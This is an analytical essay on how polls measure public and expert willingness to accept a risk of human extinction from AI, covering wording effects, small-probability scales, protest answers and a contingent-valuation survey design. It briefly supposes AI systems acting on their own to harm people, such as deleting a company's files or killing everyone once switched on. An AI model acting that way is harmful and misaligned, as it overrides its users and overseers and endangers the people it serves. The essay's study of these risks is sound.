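In Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about 63% of the 2,064 American respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this was "almost certain". But only 48% said AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. So at least 15% of the American respondents saw a moderate or higher risk and did not choose the pause.

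Some of that 15% may have high cutoffs. Others may doubt that a pause would reduce the risk, or may be undecided, since about a fifth of the sample chose neither option. The poll can't separate these groups because it doesn't state how long the pause would last or how much safer it would make AI. "Moderate" could also mean a 2% risk to one person and 30% to another.

The wording of the first option is also a problem, because a respondent who is satisfied with current chatbots may choose it on the grounds that AI is "good enough", even if they think the danger is negligible. In the economic model, this person would have a low cutoff because they expect little benefit from better AI. Someone who expects great benefits could also have a low cutoff, but because they put more weight on survival.

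Answers differed somewhat by presidential vote. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters favored a pause over continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

A ten-point difference in perceived risk goes with a 14-point difference in support for a pause. The margins of error for groups of this size are too large to attribute the extra four points to a greater tolerance of risk among Trump voters. Voters from different parties who see a moderate risk may also differ in how much they trust the government to manage a pause.

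The American result is well below the 80% of Australians who would support a ten-year delay. Some of the difference comes from Americans who chose neither option. Without them, 61% wanted a pause. Differences between the questions could explain much of the rest. Australians heard that a delay would make AI ten times safer, while Americans had to judge for themselves whether a pause would help, after a year in which many politicians had warned that China would use a pause to catch up.

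### Slowing down or stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, two answers that most surveys combine.

In the economic model, someone who wants to slow AI down but not stop it prefers later AI to both AI now and no AI, so they must think the risk will eventually be low enough to accept. If these respondents were thinking of extinction and did not expect slower development to remove all danger, then their cutoffs are above zero.

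CBS News' result doesn't show how far above zero respondents' cutoffs for acceptable risk are. A person who wants development to slow until the risk is one in a million gives the same answer as one who would be satisfied with 5%. Harm by AI models "acting on their own" may also mean something much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a program deleting a company's files.

The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI shows why a survey needs to make people choose between goals. It asked Americans how important various goals should be for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth highly. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly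 fewer said so of competing with China.

Respondents could rate every goal as highly important because they did not have to trade one off against another. At least three in ten must have rated both human control and economic growth highly. The ratings suggest that control matters to more people than innovation does, but they do not measure how much growth or innovation people would give up for it. Someone could call control "extremely important" and still accept a 5% risk of losing it in return for a cure for cancer.

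Australians in the SARA survey had to choose between broad priorities. 72% said the government should focus on managing AI's risks rather than driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. Neither question specified how much innovation the country would lose or how much safety it would gain, so the answers are closer to political priorities than to limits on acceptable risk.

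### AI researchers' priorities

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 members on a similar choice about their own field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI.

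The result is weak evidence that respondents favored caution, because hardly anyone objects to an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and each respondent could decide what "acceptable" meant. A researcher who would accept a 10% chance of extinction and one who would accept none could both choose the first option. About three quarters of the members also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so some may have rejected pursuing it directly because they considered it a waste of time rather than a danger.

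O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey measured researchers' optimism in the summer of 2024, with usable answers from 4,260 people who had recently published on AI or its applications. Among these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least equal to its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

If the AAAI members were about as optimistic as these researchers, at least 64% of them thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks and still put an acceptable risk profile before the direct pursuit of AGI. General optimism about AI would then have been compatible with rejecting the more ambitious option. The two samples may differ, though. Also, only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, so most of the researchers who chose an "acceptable" balance were probably thinking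 of misuse, misinformation and unreliable systems.

These answers may also be out of date, especially those O'Donovan and colleagues collected, which predate much of the recent progress in AI. In 2024, a researcher who thought AGI was far off had little reason to consider how much risk would be worth taking to reach it.

### No numerical choices from optimistic countries

No survey of the general public in a country highly optimistic about AI appears to have included a numerical tradeoff question about an AI catastrophe. SARA covered only Australia. The POLITICO poll covered six Western countries and gave no probabilities, and the national security survey covered only American experts.

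The Gallup poll that Chalfant describes found many optimistic countries where pollsters could ask SARA's 1% question. Answers from Singapore and Kenya would help show whether income or optimism affects cutoffs more. But if distrust of AI companies explains most of the Australian refusals, the results could depend more on whom people expect to build the technology than on income or optimism.

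## How wording and small probabilities distort answers about extinction

If pollsters asked SARA's 1% question in Singapore and Kenya, the percentages could differ for reasons unrelated to how much risk people would accept. Few people need to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and hardly anyone has had to name an acceptable chance of human extinction, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. This is easiest to see with perceived risk, which pollsters have measured in many more ways than they have measured the risk cutoff.

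### Words and percentages

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction, on a verbal scale starting at "not at all likely". It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In June, it asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26% and the median was 15%.

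In the April poll, 66% chose "not at all likely", but in June only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. About half of Americans would apparently describe extinction as "not at all likely" and still give it some chance. The longer period in the June poll explains part of the difference. If someone spreads a 15% risk evenly over the years to 2100, the chance within ten years is about 2%, and many people might call that "not at all likely".

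The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If ten people answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%, their average would be 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer 1%. These figures roughly match what Rethink Priorities found. If all ten would accept a risk of up to 5%, four of them would accept the risk they perceive. Reporting only the average would obscure those four, while reporting only the most common answer would obscure the six who would not accept the risk.

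Even a respondent who answers 15% may not mean that the danger is large. In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist on the subject, then answered "maybe like 15%".

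### Seeing a risk and being concerned

One in four Australians surveyed in October 2025 said AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and the rest said it did not, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

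The polls come from different countries, and the news changed between them, so it doesn't follow that Americans see three times as much danger. Axios reports that in September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views.

The questions also differ. Roy Morgan asked a yes-or-no question with a twenty-year limit. Taken literally, "no" means the chance is zero, but Ana, the optimist who puts it at 0.01%, would probably say no too. Quinnipiac asked about concern, with no time limit. When YouGov also asked about concern in 2023, Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might be reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

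American polls from the spring of 2023 show how much answers depend on the question, even within one country and season. The YouGov figures are the ones Rethink Priorities cites.

| Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% |
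| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects in daily life | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | AI the likeliest of several causes of extinction | 4% |

A campaigner could cite the 46% and a sceptic the 4%, and both would be quoting a real poll of Americans.

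### Numbers too small for the scale

Percentages look more precise than words, but people can only give the percentages that the survey form allows. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked American voters and AI experts how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two". Respondents answered with a slider that started at 0 and went up to 100% in steps of 1%, with a label every 20%.

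Ana could not have given her true answer of 0.01%. She would have had to leave the slider at 0, like someone who thinks extinction is impossible, or move it to 1%, which is a hundred times too high. On a phone with a five-centimetre slider, each step is half a millimetre, so a slip of the thumb could also turn 1% into 4%.

The same slider would be even worse for measuring cutoffs, because many plausible ones lie near the bottom. Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% would be recorded as zero. The 1.9% and 4.9% from Charles Jones's model, which reflect quite different attitudes to extra income, would be only 1.5 millimetres apart.

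Changing the scale can greatly change people's answers. Karger's team at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited several hundred people online, who gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people examples of rare events with known odds, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For someone willing to accept a risk of up to 1%, the first estimate is too high and the second is far below the limit.

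The second answer isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the lowest example, several people chose the lowest remaining one. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as unsure whether such people badly misjudge small probabilities or just want to convey that the risk is very low.

Examples can help when there is a true answer to check against. Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. No such figure exists for extinction by AI, so nobody can tell whether the examples made those answers more accurate.

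Giving a probability in several formats at once is a partial remedy. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, but that readers also misjudge "1 in X". They sometimes think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The paper suggests giving both a percentage and a count, such as "5%, or five out of every 100 people".

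Expertise offers limited protection against wording effects. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), AI researchers gave different forecasts depending on whether the question fixed the year and asked for a probability or fixed the probability and asked for a year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the choice between them affected the answers to every prediction question.

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in any way, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans failed to control AI. In the 2022 round of their survey, the median answer was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, although the narrow event can't be more likely than the broad one that includes it. This may be due more to people choosing round numbers than to confusion. If most people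 choose between 5% and 10%, a small difference between two groups is enough to double the median.

### Refusing at any number

A question about cutoffs has all of these problems. It also asks people to agree to something, and some will refuse because they object to the offer itself. Economists who ask what people would pay to protect a forest call this a protest answer. For example, someone who values the forest may say "nothing" because they think the polluter should pay.

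Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk in SARA probably gave protest answers without considering the offer. Counting them as ordinary refusals makes the typical cutoff look too low. Suppose 50 out of 100 people refuse, and 20 of those 50 are protesting. Of the 80 people who considered the offer, 30 refuse, or 38%, so their median cutoff is above 1%.

Discarding every refusal of this kind would bias the result in the other direction, because people who refuse on principle do have a cutoff of zero. Those who refuse out of distrust could have any cutoff. Asking people why they refused can separate the two groups, and asking whether they would accept one chance in a billion shows whether they would accept any risk above zero.

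Other respondents may notice that there is "a risk" and pay little attention to its size. Karger's follow-up suggests this, since some people seemed to use the lowest number offered to mean "very unlikely". If half of respondents would refuse a risk whether it was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, three pollsters who tested one of those numbers each would report their own number as the median cutoff, and the highest would be a hundred times the lowest. To detect this bias, a pollster can give randomly chosen groups different numbers and check whether more people refuse as the risk rises.

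People do seem to register large differences in probability. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. That 30% reflects how they ranked extinction against other problems, not how much risk they would accept in return for a benefit. They still wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction.

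### Answers that cost nothing

People who accept or refuse a risk in a survey don't face the consequences, such as dying or losing a cure. In a poll of 3,008 American voters (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may feel they can do nothing about it. Others probably wouldn't have said "likely" if the answer had committed them to anything.

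Because the answers have no consequences, a stated cutoff could be too low if respondents never expected the promised benefit and so find it easy to refuse, or too high if they find it easy to accept an imaginary danger. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". That wording mentions a drawback, but respondents who aren't waiting for a particular medicine may hardly feel it.

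The 2024 SARA survey found that four in ten Australians supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it, while nine in ten wanted a national regulator. In an online discussion of the results, one of the SARA researchers said they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the tradeoffs more salient, for instance by stating what people would lose under a policy that put safety first. The same researcher doubted that most people, themselves included, could judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10% well. The 2025 survey's questions were more demanding because they attached benefits to stated risks. Researchers could test how much the wording matters by telling half of a sample what they would lose under a safety-first policy and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

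Research on insurance gives some reason to take hypothetical answers seriously. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024) combined studies that asked people what they would pay to insure against unlikely losses. On average, respondents offered 64% of the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100, so they would pay about $64 to insure against it. The limited data from real insurance markets also showed people paying less than the expected loss, so the survey answers were at least in the right direction.

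If people treat extinction the same way, they give a small risk too little weight, and their stated cutoffs will be too high. But nobody has experience of extinction to correct their first reaction, whereas most people have lost money and some have bought insurance and regretted it.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents may never have thought about extinction by AI until a pollster mentioned it. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, 9% mentioned AI unprompted. About 17% had chosen it from a list in a YouGov poll the year before. Rethink Priorities notes that most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only two causes, which should have lowered that poll's percentages. Some people may find the danger plausible only once they see it on a list, and others may not mention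 it for fear of looking silly.

Improvised or careless answers can distort the results even if they don't lean in any particular direction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a survey of 300 Americans, reports that some participants didn't take all the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. Suppose 90 people have a true cutoff of 1%, and ten others set a slider at random between 0 and 100. The average cutoff will be about 6%, though the median will still be 1%.

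Random answers to a yes-or-no question pull the result towards 50%, so they could produce the same result as SARA's 1% item, where half of respondents refused. Respondents clearly didn't answer the whole survey at random, since 80% supported the ten-year delay. But careless answers can produce an even split more easily than any other result. Repeating the question a few weeks later would show how many people stand by their first reply.

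Participants in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* rarely changed their views on the importance of preventing extinction when researchers gave them arguments. People may therefore hold stable values on the subject even if they improvise the numbers they attach to those values.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part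 and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify any particular wording. Dietterich's concern also applies to the June 2023 American poll, which asked about a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone who read the statement before giving a percentage had just learned that prominent people took the danger seriously.

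The effects of framing can be small. When Rethink Priorities mentioned that technology leaders disagreed about a pause in AI research, 51% of respondents supported one, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. The framing may not explain this difference, because one version of YouGov's question also included an argument against the pause, and support was still 60%.

Polls differed more on a question about optimism. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile robots, and Rethink Priorities had offered more answer options for the degree of good or harm.

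A frightening description would probably lower people's cutoffs, and a glowing account of the benefits would raise them. A pollster can't avoid this by leaving out extinction, because the question would then measure the cutoff for something else. Reversing the wording for half the sample helps with simpler questions. Roy Morgan asked some Australians whether AI "creates more problems than it solves" and others whether it "solves more problems than it creates", but every respondent got the extinction question in the same form. If people tend to say yes to whatever a pollster suggests, the 25% figure is too high.

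Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and would rather fund research into each danger and benefit. This is a strong objection to questions about perceived risk, since better research could show that a respondent's 5% estimate is wrong. It is a weaker objection to questions about cutoffs, because no study of AI's dangers can determine how much danger people would accept.

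### Orderings and large gaps

Rankings change less than percentages when the question changes. In Britain, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids all ranked above AI, both when people listed causes of extinction themselves and when they chose from YouGov's list, although climate change and nuclear war swapped the top two places. A ranking from one country may not hold in another. In the 2024 SARA survey, Australians judged AI a more likely cause of extinction than a pandemic or an asteroid.

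The slider results are also more useful for comparisons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters and experts both thought existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms such as lost privacy, and that voters thought existential disasters more likely than experts did. Both groups used the same slider, so its coarseness is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Similarly, the rise in Roy Morgan's figure from 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025 is better evidence that concern grew than either number is of how many Australians think extinction is possible.

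Comparing two answers from the same person may also remove some of the error. An expert who uses "5%" loosely to mean "small but real" may do so for both the risk they perceive and the risk they would accept. The finding that 61% of American national security experts thought the risk had reached their limit could then be roughly right even if most of the underlying numbers are inaccurate.

Small differences between countries in people's risk cutoffs are less reliable than large ones because the errors may differ between countries. Suppose 55% of people refuse a 1% risk in one country and 50% in another, but 20 of every 100 people in the first country refuse as a protest, compared with five in the second. Without the protesters, 44% refuse in the first country and 47% in the second, so the order reverses. If 80% had refused in the first country, the share without protesters would be 75%, still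 far above the second country's 47%.

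## How to design a question that measures the tradeoff across countries

To compare risk cutoffs between countries, a pollster has to make the same offer to everyone and find the probability at which people start to refuse it. Environmental economists have a similar problem when they measure how much people value a clean coastline they will never visit. No market sets a price for that, so the economists describe a programme that would protect the coast, state what it would cost each household, and ask people whether they would pay. They call this method contingent valuation because the answers depend on an imagined situation.

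### Why economists ask for a vote

The method became controversial after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing such damage, appointed a panel of experts. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that these surveys could give courts a reliable starting point if they met strict conditions. One condition was that researchers ask people to vote yes or no on a programme at a stated price, instead of asking for the most they would pay.

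The panel objected to the open question because people rarely put a price on a public good, so trivial details of the survey can sway their answers. It also objected that anyone who cares about the issue can name an enormous sum without having to pay it. People voting yes or no at a stated price don't have the same reason to exaggerate. To learn how much people would pay, researchers quote different prices to randomly chosen groups and measure how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises.

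For AI, the survey has to measure what probability of extinction people would accept. "What is the largest risk you would accept?" has both faults the panel described, since few people have considered it and a campaigner can answer "zero" to make a point. "Would you accept a 1% risk?" is easier to answer.

Asking instead how much money people would give up to remove the risk might not distinguish someone with a cutoff of 0.5% from someone with a cutoff of 5%, because both might offer nearly everything they own. Growiec and Prettner calculate this payment only for log utility, because a planner with a higher γ would either refuse to build AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction.

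Asking people to accept a risk also has a drawback, because it resembles asking them to sell something, and people tend to overstate the price they would need. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017), an update of the NOAA advice, describes an experiment in which hunters asked about 60% more for their goose-hunting permits in an imaginary sale than in a real one. Stated cutoffs may therefore be lower than the risk people would actually accept. To check, the pollster can tell some respondents that AI has already brought both the benefit and the risk, and ask whether they would give up the benefit to remove the risk.

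### A working example from particle physics

*Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) applied contingent valuation to discoveries with no known use. It surveyed 1,022 students in Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Interviewers described the machine and asked each student whether they would make a single payment of €30 towards it, giving up other personal spending. 14% said yes, 49% said no and 37% did not know.

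The same students then chose a yearly tax of €0, €0.50, €1 or €2, payable for 30 years. About 65% chose at least €1 a year, which adds up to at least €30, but only 14% would pay €30 at once. Some of the difference is reasonable, because students expect to earn more later. But a survey about AI could produce a similar gap by describing a 1% risk as "1 in 3,000 each year for 30 years", so it should tell respondents in every country the total 30-year risk.

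Catalano and colleagues estimated that the average student would pay €7.70. Since every student was asked only about a price of €30, a statistical model had to estimate how many would pay other amounts. If the students who didn't vote yes would have paid nothing, the average would be about €4.30. Quoting different prices to different groups would have reduced this uncertainty. Arrow and colleagues also warn against generalising from students, whose age and education differ too much from those of other adults.

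### Writing the question

The following draft applies these lessons to AI. It is for respondents whose randomly assigned risk is 1% and whose benefit is a longer life:

> Suppose all countries decide together whether anyone may build a far more capable kind of AI. If they allow it, people in every country will live about 20 years longer in good health, but incomes will grow no faster than before. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that the AI will kill every human being soon after it is switched on. If they forbid it, nobody will ever build it, and medicine and incomes will improve at the usual pace. Other dangers, such as war, will be the same either way. Should they allow it or forbid it?

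#### Define the catastrophe

The draft describes extinction because Charles Jones's model does, and because "kill every human being" is hard to misunderstand. A disaster with a fixed death toll, such as ten million, would be easier to imagine and closer to the one in the survey of American national security experts. A separate group should vote on that version even if extinction is the main interest. If people don't accept a higher risk of the smaller disaster, they are probably reacting to the idea of a disaster rather than its size. Arrow and colleagues cite a survey with this fault, in which people would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000.

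#### State the alternative

In the draft, the alternative is a world that never builds advanced AI. This matches the definition of the cutoff in Jones's model, but some respondents won't believe that every country would obey a ban. They may find it easier to believe that the same AI could arrive ten years later at a lower risk. That version is also closer to the choice governments face, but it measures how much delay people would accept for more safety, so the two versions need separate groups of respondents. The draft includes the sentence about other dangers because someone who expects AI to prevent a nuclear war would otherwise count that as an extra benefit.

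#### Separate income from years of life

SARA's 1% item is a good starting point, but it combined 20 more years of life with a solution to climate change, so nobody can tell which benefit people were weighing. The draft question offers only the extra years. Another group of respondents should be told that incomes will double every seven years instead of every 35 (10% annual growth instead of 2%), but that people will not live any longer.

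In a country where incomes have recently doubled every 15 years, a baseline in which they double every 35 would sound like a slump. A believable baseline for each country is better than a uniform one, because analysts can put each country's own growth rate into the formula afterwards, but they can't correct for respondents who didn't believe the scenario.

#### Say who receives the benefits

If the question promises benefits to "people in every country", a Kenyan and a Californian respond to the same tradeoff, though the Kenyan may doubt that promise. Telling another group of respondents that most gains will go to the countries that build the AI would show how much the distribution affects people's answers.

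#### Show the probability

Johnston and colleagues list grids and ladders among the pictures that help people understand risks, often alongside a number. A grid of 10,000 dots suits this question because it can show risks from 0.01% (one coloured dot) to 5% (500 dots) on the same scale.

Comparing the risk to coin tosses also helps, because their odds are the same in every country. A 0.1% risk is about the chance of ten heads in a row, and 0.01% is about the chance of thirteen. Familiar dangers such as road accidents are less suitable because they are much more common in some countries than in others. Comparisons to lightning or wasp stings also bring death to mind, which may affect the vote.

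#### Ask for one vote at one risk

Each respondent votes on a single probability, chosen at random from 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Another option is the "threshold technique", which varies the risk until the respondent changes their answer. The arthritis study used it, and so did *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for rare inherited diseases. The technique gives a cutoff for each person and needs fewer people, but the first risk shown can influence all the later answers.

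A pollster can hold the vote first and then vary the risk. Johnston and colleagues note that if respondents don't know more questions are coming, those questions should not distort their first answer. The main results should use only the first votes.

Arrow and colleagues wanted surveys to include a "no answer" option. Johnston and colleagues consider it optional, since research suggests that most people who choose it would otherwise vote no. The option is worth keeping in questions about extinction, because counting undecided people as opponents would lower the cutoff.

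#### Ask about perceived risk separately

The pollster should ask respondents how likely they think extinction by AI is after the vote, so that their estimate doesn't influence how they vote. A good model is the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, which asked Americans separately how likely various global risks were and how bad they would be. But the lowest option for likelihood was "less than 5%", which the researchers coded as 2.5%, so Ana's 0.01% would have counted the same as 4%. Options that fall by a factor of ten, from "1 in 10" to "1 in a million", with a separate "no chance at all", would distinguish the two.

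Researchers should add two questions, one on whether respondents believed the stated risk and one on how likely they thought they were to get the benefit. Doubts about either could explain why a respondent refused the offer, as they may have in SARA.

#### Ask people why they refused

Arrow and colleagues recommend asking everyone "Why did you vote yes/no?" and sorting the answers. For AI, the categories should separate people who found the risk too high from those who distrusted the offer or rejected it on principle. Catalano and colleagues found only five protest answers among their students, but an offer that risks killing everyone will probably attract many more. Anyone who refuses should also get the follow-up offer, with a risk of one in a billion.

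Arrow and colleagues warn that if a pollster discards every awkward answer, the people who remain may be so interested and well informed that they no longer represent the public. The pollster should therefore report the cutoff both with and without the protesters.

#### Test understanding

A few short questions can check whether respondents know that 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 1 in 1,000, and that in the scenario nobody gets the extra years without AI. Excluding everyone who fails could distort comparisons between countries. In a 2025 survey by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, the share who failed a demanding attention check ranged from 28% in South Africa to 53% in India. Excluding them hardly changed the results, but a pollster can only find that out by running the analysis with and without them.

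#### Translate and pretest

A second translator should turn each translation back into the original language to catch errors such as "extinction" becoming "disaster". Johnston and colleagues suggest at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more for unfamiliar subjects, followed by a small trial survey. Each language needs its own pretests, since a story that Germans find plausible may seem absurd to Brazilians.

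A vote may seem implausible in countries where people don't decide such matters by ballot, and respondents who fear their government may give whatever answer seems safe. The pollster could instead ask respondents in every country what they would advise. Where few people have internet access, an online panel will miss most of the poor, whose cutoffs are of particular interest.

### Choosing between packages

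In contingent valuation, respondents consider one complete offer, while in a conjoint experiment they choose between two packages with randomly drawn features. If people choose packages with a certain feature more often than packages without it, that feature must have caused the difference, because everything else varies at random.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method to study preferences about AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

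People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The result implies that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis, even though Chinese respondents had the highest average support for regulating AI.

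China is also one of the most optimistic countries in the Gallup poll, so its result would fit a link between optimism and high cutoffs, but it would fit equally well if Chinese respondents thought AI less dangerous. Across the survey, people who saw more risk in AI had a stronger preference for safety. No proposal stated how large the danger was or how much the safer rules would reduce innovation.

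Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate each proposal from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents rated everything higher, probably because of how they use such scales. Forced choices avoid this problem, which is a good reason to compare countries by votes.

#### Adding a probability of catastrophe

To measure cutoffs, a survey would need packages that each state a probability of extinction, a gain in income, a gain in years of life and a launch date. One option in every pair should be a world without advanced AI. Otherwise, people who would refuse both packages would have to pick one. The analysis gives each feature a weight. If 20 more years of life add 1.2 to a package's score, and extinction risk subtracts 0.8 at 1% and 1.6 at 5%, then a risk of about 3% cancels the benefit, because 1.2 is halfway between 0.8 and 1.6.

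Health researchers calculate the maximum acceptable risk in this way. But Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that the usual figure holds all other risks fixed, whereas patients have to accept all of a treatment's risks at once. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, for example, the patients who would accept up to an 8% risk of death would accept a 30% risk of hospitalisation only if there were no risk of death. Similarly, the highest extinction risk someone would accept might fall if AI also brought a 20% chance of mass unemployment.

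The researchers calculated those limits only for patients who were willing to trade risks for benefits. Doing the same for AI would leave out everyone who refuses to accept any risk of extinction, which would make the public look more tolerant of that risk than it is.

Conjoint experiments get more information from each person, but reading nine pairs of packages with four or five features each is tiring, and people may start to look at only one feature. A single vote is the better main measure for comparing countries. A conjoint experiment with part of the sample could then show how much the benefits, the launch date and the recipients matter.

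### From votes to a national cutoff

Suppose the draft question produces these invented results in one country, with 600 people in each group.

| Stated risk of extinction | Share who accept |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% |

Half of people accept a 1% risk, so the median cutoff is 1%.

The mean is harder to calculate, because nobody has stated an exact cutoff. The votes do give a lower bound. The 30% who accept a 5% risk must have cutoffs of at least 5%. Another 20% accept 1% but not 5%, so theirs are at least 1%. A further 10% have cutoffs of at least 0.1%, and 10% more of at least 0.01%. The remaining 30% count as zero. The lower bound is therefore

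0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.01% ≈ 1.7%

If everyone's cutoff were instead as high as their group's vote allows, the mean would be about 31%, because the 30% who accepted a 5% risk might accept any risk. The lower bound on the mean also depends on which risks the pollster chose. If a fifth group had voted on a 20% risk and 10% had accepted it, the lower bound would rise to 3.2% without anyone changing their mind, while the median would still be 1%.

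A third way to read the results is to suppose that a minority can veto a risk. Because 30% refuse even a 0.01% risk, the country accepts none of the risks in the survey if a minority of that size has a veto.

| Real risk | Majority vote (median 1%) | Lower-bound mean (1.7%) | Veto by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 1.5% | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| 3% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

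A referendum would follow the median cutoff, while the mean takes into account how much people stand to gain or lose. In Jones's model, a person's net gain from launching AI is V_AI × (cutoff − risk). If everyone's future with AI (V_AI) is worth the same, total gains exceed total losses whenever the risk is below the mean cutoff. But the people who gain can't take on the others' risk, because everyone faces the same chance of dying.

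The veto follows the medical rule that a majority of patients can't consent to surgery for the rest. A strict veto would let one person block any technology that might kill a stranger, which few societies would tolerate. Requiring a two-thirds majority is a possible compromise. If we interpolate between the groups on a logarithmic scale, two thirds of this country would accept a risk of about 0.02%, one fiftieth of the median.

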